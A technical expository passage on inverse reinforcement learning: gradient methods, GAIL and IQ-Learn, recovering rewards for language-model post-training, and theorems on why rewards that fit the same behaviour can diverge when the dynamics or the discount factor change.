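Most of the maximum-entropy method's computing cost comes from one term of its gradient. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give the gradient of the log-likelihood for any reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ that varies smoothly with its parameters $\theta$:

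$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the difference between observed and expected features. The expectation over the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is an average over recorded trajectories. The expectation over $\pi_\theta$, the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, takes most of the computation. A basic implementation adjusts the reward in an outer loop and, after each adjustment, plans from scratch in an inner loop. If planning takes an hour and the fit needs a thousand adjustments, the job takes about six weeks.

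Researchers have made the inner loop require less computation, replaced it with samples, stopped it early, or removed it. Several of these methods produce a good imitator but not a reward that a learner could use in another environment.

### A neural network as the reward

In 2015, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If $D_E(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits state $s$ and $D_\theta(s)$ is how often the model predicts a visit, the gradient for a reward on states is

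$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s \big(D_E(s) - D_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s) .$$

Suppose drivers cross a certain junction on 40% of trips and the model predicts 25%. The difference of 0.15 is the error signal at that junction. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, uses this signal to adjust the network so that the reward there rises.

A network can represent interactions that a weighted sum can't, such as drivers who dislike steep roads only when they are narrow. If the only features are miles of motorway and miles of side street, it doesn't help with the commuter who always takes the mixed route. The reward still adds up segment by segment, so the network can only assign one value to each type of road, as the weighted sum did. Training also still requires the inner loop. But the result is an explicit reward, which anyone can evaluate on a new road with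 the same features.

### Planning for the whole world's roads

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the largest published application of the method, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) kept exact planning and made it much faster. Their road network had 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips from two weeks of navigation data and checked the results on another 10 million.

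They divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward model to each. They also merged consecutive road segments where a driver has no choice to make, and split up the few junctions with many exits. These two changes together made training 2.7 times as fast. Their main change to the algorithm was receding-horizon planning, which uses the soft-optimal calculation only for the next $H$ steps. Beyond that, they assume the driver follows the single best route to the destination, which standard route-finding software computes quickly.

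An infinite horizon gives the 2008 path model, a horizon of one gives the older action-by-action model, and a horizon of zero gives maximum-margin planning. The most accurate setting was $H=10$, which also trained 70% faster than the path model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may weigh many options for the road just ahead and only approximate the rest of the route. The results bear on whether people compare whole routes or decide at each junction, but the differences in accuracy are small. The table shows the percentage of driving routes that each model predicted exactly in nine test cities.

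| Reward model | Action by action | Full path model | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| One parameter per road segment | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Network plus one parameter per segment | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of planner. Predicting the fastest route gave 40.3% accuracy, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised accuracy to 42.7%.

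Worldwide, the final driving model matched 49.6% of routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline. Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. Their gains over the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method were only 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively, and they used a loose significance threshold (p below 0.122).

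Giving each road segment its own parameter limits transfer, because a parameter fitted to one street doesn't help predict how people will drive on another. Some of these parameters compensate for map errors rather than represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. If someone later corrected the map without refitting the model, the leftover reward would attract drivers for no good reason. The regional models also predicted less well outside their own regions.

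The rewards transfer between destinations, and Google's routing service depends on this. A road segment has the same reward wherever the driver is going, so Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with an ordinary route search. A policy would need separate instructions for every destination.

### Sampling when the dynamics are unknown

A road map tells the planner where each turn leads. A robot arm that pours a drink has no such map, and its states are continuous, so there is no list of them to sweep through. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, replaces the sum over all paths with a sample. It draws $M$ paths from some policy $q$ and estimates the expected features as a weighted average:

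$$\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \frac{\sum_{j} w_j f(\tau_j)}{\sum_{j} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{\prod_t q(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

This is importance sampling. The weights correct for $q$ drawing some paths more often than the reward model would and others less often. The transition probabilities appear in both the model and the sampler, so they cancel. The robot still has to try out its actions, but nobody has to specify their effects in advance. However, the cancellation relies on the dynamics term in the 2008 path formula, so when outcomes are random, the estimate shares that formula's flaw of counting luck as choice.

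A poor sampler gives poor estimates. The driver in the earlier example has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 turns and correct probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. If $q$ draws the route without turns only 1% of the time, a sample of 50 routes has about a 60% chance of missing it. The estimate, based only on the other two routes, is then typically about 1.3 expected turns, when the true figure is 0.5. The gradient therefore pushes the weight on turns further down even though it is already correct.

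The best sampler would draw paths in proportion to $e^{r_\theta(\tau)}$, which is the distribution the inner loop was meant to find. Guided cost learning approaches this distribution gradually. After each batch of samples, it updates the reward slightly, then trains the sampler a little towards the new reward. By the end, the sampler is a trained policy, and the reward is a separate network that can be used to train a new policy in another environment.

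This alternation resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. Later in 2016, Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine showed that the resemblance is exact for a particular discriminator. If real examples have density $p$ and fakes have density $q$, the best possible discriminator is $p/(p+q)$. Substituting the maximum-entropy formula for $p$ gives

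$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r_\theta(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}, \qquad \log D - \log(1-D) = r_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau) .$$

Training this discriminator to separate demonstrations from samples fits the reward $r_\theta$. A generator that maximises the right-hand expression is maximising the reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes it soft-optimal. At the end of training $q$ equals $e^{r_\theta}/Z$, so the discriminator gives 0.5 for every path. The reward survives because it is a separate part of the formula. (Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, applies a similar construction to single steps instead of whole paths.)

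### Why GAIL leaves no reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon also published in 2016, uses a discriminator without this internal structure. It is an ordinary classifier that looks at one state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator. The learner earns more for actions that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. If $\mu_E(s,a)$ and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted shares of time that the demonstrator and the learner spend on each state and action, the best classifier is

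$$D(s,a) = \frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)+\mu_\pi(s,a)} .$$

Suppose both drivers reach a junction equally often, and the demonstrator turns left 80% of the time. If the learner turns left 20% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so training makes the learner turn left more often. If it overshoots to 95%, $D$ becomes 0.46 for left and 0.8 for right, and training makes it turn left less often. Once the learner also turns left 80% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both.

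GAIL produces a useful policy, but its discriminator doesn't provide a useful reward for training a new learner. When the original learner matches the demonstrator everywhere, the discriminator's output $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, and a constant reward gives a new learner no reason to prefer one action over another. A discriminator from earlier in training wouldn't work either, because it only captures how a half-trained learner differed from the demonstrator in one environment.

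A policy learned by GAIL can be much better than a cloned one. Zeng and colleagues trained several methods on a single demonstrated trajectory of a simulated one-legged robot hopping. Behavioural cloning scored 20, GAIL scored 2,816, and the demonstrator scored 3,593. The advantage was smaller on a four-legged robot, where cloning scored 760, GAIL 1,154 and the demonstrator 5,926.

### IQ-Learn: a reward hidden in a value function

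Planning normally starts from a reward and works out $Q(s,a)$. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes the other way. Any choice of $Q$ immediately gives a soft value $V$ and a soft-optimal policy. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation then gives the only reward for which this $Q$ would be correct:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') .$$

So the algorithm can search over $Q$ directly, and the inner loop disappears. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite one version of its objective in a way that shows what the search does. It minimises the following average over the demonstrations:

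$$\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log\pi(a\mid s) .$$

The final term is behavioural cloning, and the expression in brackets is the implied reward in units of the temperature. The method clones the demonstrator while penalising large implied rewards, and this penalty links each action to the states that follow it. At $\lambda=0$ the method reduces to plain cloning.

The reward is less reliable than the policy. $Q$ combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, so it depends on the dynamics of the source environment, and the reward is recovered by subtracting one large estimate from another. Suppose taking the road to the bridge has a true $Q$ of −20 and the rest of the trip has a value of −18, so the reward for the road itself is −2. If a network estimates these values as −21 and −17.1, both are within 5%, but the implied reward is −3.9. Zeng and colleagues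 criticize IQ-Learn for this, arguing that its estimated $Q$ does not satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly, so the reward it implies can be inaccurate even where the imitation is good.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

Zeng and colleagues wanted to keep an explicit reward without solving the planning problem at each step. They write the maximum-likelihood fit as a two-level problem. The upper level chooses the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most likely, and the lower level finds the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

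Each iteration of the algorithm improves the policy once under the current reward, samples one trajectory from the new policy and one from the demonstrations, and moves the reward parameters along the difference between the gradients of the two trajectories' rewards. The policy is never fully optimised, so this difference is a biased estimate of the true gradient. Small reward steps limit the bias because the policy converges quickly enough to track a slowly changing reward.

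With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for a run of $K$ steps, the average gap between the policy and the soft-optimal one and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving either takes about four times as many steps. If the reward is a neural network, this guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a reward where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best one, but if the reward is a weighted sum of features, every such point is a global optimum. The learner has to keep acting in the environment, but it doesn't need a formula for the dynamics.

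The transfer experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, with demonstrations from a normal ant and a disabled ant as the learner. One test recovered a reward from the normal ant and trained the disabled ant on it. The other ran the whole inference on the disabled ant, using the normal ant's demonstrations. The experiments also included AIRL, IQ-Learn and f-IRL, a method that fits a reward by matching the states the demonstrator visits.

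| Method | Reward from the normal ant, reused | Reward fitted on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.4 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| Two-level maximum likelihood | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| Trained on the true reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

The two-level method did best in both tests, but its reused reward produced only 59% of the score that the true reward did. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because Zeng and colleagues restricted their reward to depend on states alone, which they expected to help transfer, while IQ-Learn's reward depends on actions too. They had a version of their method with actions in the reward, but didn't report transfer results for it.

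### Writing text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The dynamics are known and deterministic, because the next state is the old text with the token added. The reward is missing, however, because most writing tasks have no equivalent of winning a game.

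Many of the difficulties with robots disappear with language models. The dynamics are deterministic, so without discounting, the path model and the causal model are equivalent. But there are far too many possible texts to list, and estimating the learner's expected behaviour requires generating text from the model, which is slow. Transfer also means something different. The dynamics cannot change, because adding a token works the same way in every text, but the prompts, the kind of task and the model being trained can all change.

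Developers usually train language models on demonstrated text by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each next token. This is behavioural cloning, and its errors can compound because each mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the model makes more. Sun and van der Schaar cite a result that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's states can make on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ errors over $T$ steps. Training on the states the learner itself reaches, with the demonstrator supplying the right actions, reduces this to the order of $T\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10 and $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

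In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared GAIL and IQ-Learn with fine-tuning on models from Google's T5 and PaLM 2 families, with up to 3 billion parameters in the T5 experiments. IQ-Learn slightly improved performance in summarising, translating and solving school mathematics problems, and produced more varied text. The improvements were greater when the demonstrations were long or few, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. GAIL worked on T5 only when it started from a fine-tuned model, and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. Having the model practise by generating its own text barely improved IQ-Learn's accuracy, though it did increase variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that practice helps less here than in robotics because a model that can only add tokens cannot undo a mistake.

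They also checked whether the recovered rewards correlated with output quality. For summaries, the rank correlation between a text's total reward and its word overlap with a reference summary was 0.64. The correlation was 0.43 with a standard quality score for translation, and only 0.17 with whether the answer was correct for mathematics. Rewards extracted from plain fine-tuning had correlations close to zero. The main experiments didn't train another model on the recovered rewards.

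### Training language models on recovered rewards

Experiments since 2025 have trained on them. An explicit reward is useful partly because engineers can change it. *rePIRL* (2026), which describes a method for recovering token-level rewards, gives the example of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions often include redundant steps. A learner that copied the model would reproduce those steps, but an engineer who has the reward can add a penalty for length before training the learner.

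A fine-tuned model already contains a reward of sorts. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn for undiscounted text with no extra penalty on the reward. The soft Bellman equations then give

$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) ,$$

so the log-probability of each token is a reward plus potential shaping. This looks like a free reward, but optimising it with the usual entropy bonus at temperature 1 achieves nothing. The exponential of a text's total reward is the probability that the fine-tuned model already gives it, so the soft-optimal policy is the fine-tuned model itself. Without the bonus, training favours short texts, since each additional token can only lower the total. When Li and colleagues trained on the log-probabilities alone, the results lost to plain fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons.

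Li and colleagues got better results by taking the fine-tuned model's log-probability for each token and subtracting the log-probability from a half-trained version of the same model. This training reward is high for tokens that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, and it removes most of the bias towards short texts. They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on this reward with the same prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new models won between 55% and 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned ones across three sets of prompts. The proof about log-probabilities helps explain where the reward comes from, but the improvement depended on the subtraction, which changes what the reward favours.

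Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, recover a reward by adversarial training instead. In their model, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the original language model times an exponential of its reward. Their initial design used a critic that judged answers one at a time, and it had the same problem as GAIL. As the learner approached the demonstrator, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. The final version shows the critic a demonstrated answer and a learner's answer side by side and lets it declare a tie.

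The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were combining four numbers to make 24, solving a broad set of mathematics problems, and writing poetry. For tasks with checkable answers, the experiments also included a model trained on whether its answers were correct.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Training on true correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
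| Making 24, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (wins against the demonstrated poem) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Training with the critic's reward came close to training with true correctness on the number puzzle but was almost nine points behind on the harder mathematics. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the poetry result reflects one model's judgments. The critic also raised accuracy after training, from 49.1% to 57.9%, when the 3-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and the critic picked one by knockout tournament.

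Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested reuse more directly. Their critic scores the tokens of a worked solution. To keep it from relying only on the demonstrator's style, they counted a learner's solution as good if its final answer matched the demonstration's, and added demonstrations with deliberate errors to the bad examples. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, matching a solution's answer to a correct demonstration's is very close to checking the answer, although they describe the method as needing no external verifier.

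Training on this reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. The version that scored only the final token was usually best. Scoring every token could work badly. On school mathematics problems, one model reached 85.8% with the final-token reward, 70.1% with fine-tuning and 38.4% with the token-by-token reward. Li and colleagues instead found that token-by-token rewards worked better, possibly because their reward came from two frozen models, while Fanconi and colleagues' critic kept changing during training, so its errors on individual tokens changed too.

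To test transfer, Fanconi and colleagues took rewards learned with two models on mathematics, medical and general science questions. They used each reward to choose among 16 answers that a different model, a fine-tuned Qwen, had written to each question in the three datasets. Accuracy improved over a random choice in all 18 combinations, by as much as 13 points when the reward came from a different dataset. This is good evidence that the rewards capture more than the style of one dataset. But the test only applied the rewards to answers the model already writes. Training can push a model towards answers it would never have written, where the reward may be wrong. In some of their training runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

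## Which rewards explain the same behaviour, and why do they part in a new environment?

Each of these methods returns a single reward. Cao and colleagues described all the other rewards that fit equally well when the demonstrator is soft-optimal. They assumed ideal data, with a record so long that counting how often the demonstrator takes each action and where the actions lead gives the exact policy $\pi$ and dynamics $P$. They also assumed that we know the temperature $\lambda$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, so only the reward is unknown.

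### One free number for every state

Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The theorem says that exactly one reward has $v$ as its soft value function and $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \;+\; v(s) .$$

The proof is short. The soft Bellman equations define $Q(s,a)$ as the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. If $v$ is the value function, the terms in $v(s')$ cancel and leave $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. To check that $v$ really is the value function, put this $Q$ into the other Bellman equation:

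$$\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda} = v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = v(s) ,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the equations, and when $\gamma$ is below 1 they have only one solution. The soft-optimal policy is then $e^{(Q-v)/\lambda}$, which is $\pi$.

The formula also covers every reward for which $\pi$ is soft-optimal. If such a reward has value function $V$, then $\lambda\log\pi = Q - V$, and writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives the formula with $v = V$.

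We can get the same answer by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward is a list of $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints on them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ degrees of freedom, one for each state. In the 16-state FrozenLake problem, which has four actions, the reward has 64 entries and the demonstrator's policy gives 48 independent constraints, so 16 degrees of freedom remain. One of these is choosing the same $v$ for every state, which only adds a constant to the reward and is harmless. The other 15 can change the rewards the learner expects in different states.

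The demonstrator's policy does settle how much better one action is than another once everything that follows has been included. In any state,

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} .$$

Behaviour in one environment doesn't reveal how much of that difference comes from the action itself and how much comes from the states it leads to. Cao and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty, because $Q$ mixes immediate reward with preferences over the future.

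We would learn even less from a demonstrator who always took the best action, since we could tell which action is best but not by how much. Some randomness in the demonstrations is useful because the frequency of worse choices indicates how much worse the demonstrator considers them.

### When the reward is only the policy

The simplest choice in the theorem is $v = 0$, which gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) .$$

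The logarithm of the demonstrator's own policy is therefore a valid recovered reward. Suppose a commuter at a junction turns towards the bridge 90% of the time and towards the ring road 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward is −0.11 for turning towards the bridge and −2.30 for turning towards the ring road. An agent that is soft-optimal for this reward doesn't need to plan, because every state has a value of zero.

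This reward is useless for transfer. If we replace $P$ with any other dynamics, $v = 0$ still solves the soft Bellman equations, because the dynamics enter them only through the expected next value, which is zero. The soft-optimal policy is therefore $\pi$ in every environment and at every discount factor. When the bridge closes, a learner trained on this reward at the same temperature still turns towards it 90% of the time, exactly as a policy copied by behavioural cloning would. For the same reason, training a fine-tuned language model on its own log-probabilities with the usual entropy bonus leaves the model unchanged.

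A good fit doesn't show whether inverse reinforcement learning has recovered anything beyond the policy. The rewards that fit include the demonstrator's actual reward, which would transfer perfectly, and a reward that merely copies the policy, which transfers no better than cloning. Both have the same likelihood however many demonstrations we collect from the source environment.

### Potential shaping

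Take two rewards from this family, one built from $v_1$ and the other from $v_2$, and let $\Phi = v_1 - v_2$. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that they differ by

$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

This is potential shaping, averaged over possible next states. In its original form, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Engineers use it to give a learner hints, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal, as Cao and colleagues recount.

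Shaping works like a deposit. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and $\Phi$ is 10 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else. A driver who moves onto the bridge receives an extra 9, and on leaving it one step later pays 10. Discounted by one step, that payment is worth 9, so the driver gains nothing by the detour. Over a whole trajectory, the payments cancel in the same way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) .$$

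Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the driver can't do anything about that.

### Redistribution over next states

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. Some methods also let it depend on the state the action leads to, which allows a second kind of ambiguity. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change while their average stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this redistribution.

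Suppose a driver who tries to take a certain exit succeeds 90% of the time and misses it 10% of the time. One reward gives 0 for either outcome. Another gives 1 for making the exit and −9 for missing it. Both average zero, since $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so the driver has the same reason to try for the exit under either. The reward for an outcome that never occurs can take any value. If nobody can get from the suburbs to the city centre in one step, a recovered reward could assign a million to that step without affecting the fit.

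Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. When a reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution alone can't change it, but redistribution combined with shaping can. Shaping first adds a term that depends on the next state, and redistribution then replaces this term with its average. This produces the family of rewards that Cao and colleagues found.

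These differences between rewards don't matter in the source environment. Redistribution keeps the expected reward of every action the same, and shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting state from every policy's expected total. The recovered reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the demonstrator's reward. A learner trained on it will do as well in the source environment as one trained on the demonstrator's reward, provided the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the data are perfect.

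The corresponding result is weaker for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour determines which policies are optimal but, except in the very smallest problems, not how the others rank. An engineer who can't find an optimal policy and uses the recovered reward to choose between two imperfect ones could therefore pick the worse one, even in the source environment.

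### What goes wrong when the dynamics change

Averaged shaping contains the source dynamics $P$, which is why it can fail elsewhere. Suppose the recovered reward differs from the demonstrator's by a term of this kind:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_E(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

In a target environment with dynamics $P'$, the harmless shaping term would be the same expression with $P'$ in place of $P$. Adding and subtracting it gives

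$$\hat r = r_E + \underbrace{\gamma P'\Phi - \Phi}_{\text{harmless in the target}} + \underbrace{\gamma(P-P')\Phi}_{\text{error}} ,$$

where $P\Phi$ is short for the average of $\Phi$ over the next states. The error is the discounted difference between the potential that the action used to lead to and the potential that it leads to now.

For example, a visitor stands in a hall with two doors. The right door leads to a room worth 1 and the left door to a room worth 0, and the visit ends after the room. The temperature is 1. No discounting is needed because the visit is so short, and Cao and colleagues give a version of their formula for problems with a fixed end. A soft-optimal visitor goes right with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%.

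A recovered reward that gives 1 for going right and nothing for being in either room also makes the visitor go right 73% of the time, so no number of visits will provide evidence against it. We can get it from the demonstrator's reward by shaping, with a potential of 1 in the good room and 0 elsewhere. This adds 1 to the reward for the door that leads to the good room and subtracts 1 from the reward for being in that room.

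Then someone swaps the rooms, so that the good one is on the left. A learner trained on the demonstrator's reward would go left 73% of the time and reach the good room as often as before. The learner trained on the recovered reward still goes right 73% of the time, so it reaches the good room only 27% of the time. In the formula, the error is +1 for going right and −1 for going left. Without the bonus for randomness, a learner trained on the recovered reward always goes right and never reaches the good room.

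These two rewards belong to a larger family. For any number $x$, a reward of $1-x$ for going right and $x$ for being in the good room totals 1 on the right-hand route, and so fits the visits perfectly. The demonstrator's reward has $x = 1$, and the reward for going right has $x = 0$. Once the rooms are swapped, the total is $x$ for going left and $1-x$ for going right, so the learner's behaviour depends entirely on $x$, which the data don't determine.

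In practice, details of the algorithm, such as its starting point or a penalty on large rewards, determine which of these rewards it returns. A penalty doesn't help here, because it splits the credit evenly between the action and its result when nothing in the data favours either. Among all rewards that fit the visits perfectly, the one with the smallest sum of squares gives a quarter each to going right and to being in the good room, and minus a quarter each to going left and to being in the bad room. After the swap, both routes add up to zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

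Some changes of dynamics are harmless. If $\Phi$ is the same everywhere, the error is zero. If the change shifts the probabilities of the next states by the same amounts for every state and action, the error is a constant, which is also harmless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states. In one version the next state is the first one with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does, and in the other with probability 0.25. Exactly the same shaping terms are harmless in both. The harm depends on how a change alters the consequences of one choice relative to another, and swapping the rooms reverses those consequences.

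### Shaping that survives a move

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment if it keeps its original form, in which $\gamma\Phi(s')$ uses the actual next state rather than an average under the source dynamics. The discounted shaping terms along any trajectory then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, regardless of the dynamics. This requires only that the discount factor stay the same.

In the example with the doors, this would mean giving a reward of 1 for entering the good room, through whichever door, and nothing for being in it. As long as the good room is on the right, this is the same as giving a reward for going right. After the swap, a learner rewarded for entering the good room goes left 73% of the time, as it should.

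Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards agree about every choice between lotteries over trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping in this original form and multiplication by a positive number. So narrowing the reward down this far would be enough for any dynamics with the same discount factor.

Making the reward depend on the next state doesn't guarantee that it transfers, because the source environment can't show which form of shaping a recovered reward contains. Nobody went right and ended up in the bad room, so the data don't determine the reward for that transition. A reward network that takes the current state, the action and the next state as inputs could attribute the reward to either the action or the room and still fit the data. The extra input makes a transferable reward possible, but it also allows all the rewards that differ by redistribution.

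### No guarantee for any change

Skalse and Abate prove general theorems about these failures. The first is that if the target dynamics differ from the source dynamics, even for one action in one state, then there are two rewards that produce identical behaviour in the source environment but have different optimal policies in the target. This holds for any behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, including those of soft-optimal demonstrators, optimal demonstrators, and demonstrators that choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*/\lambda}$.

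The proof needs only two equations. For an action whose outcomes have probabilities $P$ in the source and $P'$ in the target, we look for rewards $R(s')$ on the outcomes with

$$\sum_{s'}P(s')R(s') = \text{the average the data require}, \qquad \sum_{s'}P'(s')R(s') = \text{any number we like} .$$

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so a solution always exists. The recovered reward can therefore have any expected value for an action whose outcomes have changed.

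Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which the agent slips. An attempt to move right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards give the same values with the opposite sign for the corresponding moves to the left. Nobody could distinguish these rewards by watching the agent on the slippery grid. If the agent stops slipping, the diagonal moves no longer happen, and the first reward leads it to go right while the second leads it to go left.

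Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their second theorem shows that, for any behaviour the demonstrator might show and any change of dynamics, two rewards that both fit the behaviour can be as close as we like to a distance of 1 in the target environment. The proof takes a reward that fits and adds a multiple of a second reward, which averages zero for every action in the source but not in the target. This doesn't change the fit, but as the multiple grows, the added part outweighs the original reward in the target. Adding a large multiple and subtracting it therefore give two rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders there.

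Two further theorems say the same about the discount factor. Suppose the shaping was harmless at $\gamma$, but we train the learner with $\gamma'$. Then

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(\gamma'\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s') ,$$

and the last term is an error, even if the dynamics are the same and the shaping is in its original form. Skalse and Abate's example has an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at one place on the way. Give the stop a potential of 100. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gains 90 on arriving there and loses 100 one step later, so the two cancel. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the later loss counts for 95, and the stop now looks worse by 5. With a potential of −100 it would look better by 5.

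These theorems require only that the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. The discount factor is easy to overlook because it seems like a setting of the training algorithm rather than part of the environment. An engineer who raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 to make the learner more patient also changes which behaviour is optimal under the recovered reward.

As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, the theorems about dynamics don't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, because redistribution alone can't change such a reward. The reward for going right is of this kind, but it still fails because averaged shaping remains. Some changes of dynamics are harmless for these rewards, like the one in the two-state example, but we can't assume that any given change will be.

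### A guarantee for small changes

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these theorems. They prove that a reward recovered from a single demonstrator does transfer to environments whose dynamics are close enough to those of the source. They measure success by the shortfall introduced earlier, which is how much worse the learner does on the demonstrator's reward than the best possible policy in the target. With the discount factor fixed, the shortfall is at most

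$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta\Big\} .$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal for the recovered reward in the source environment, so it is zero with perfect data. The angle $\theta$ measures how far the set of harmless shaping terms tilts when the dynamics change from $P$ to $P'$, and goes to zero as $P'$ approaches $P$. The numbers $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the temperature, the discount factor and the size of the problem. $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards the method is allowed to return.

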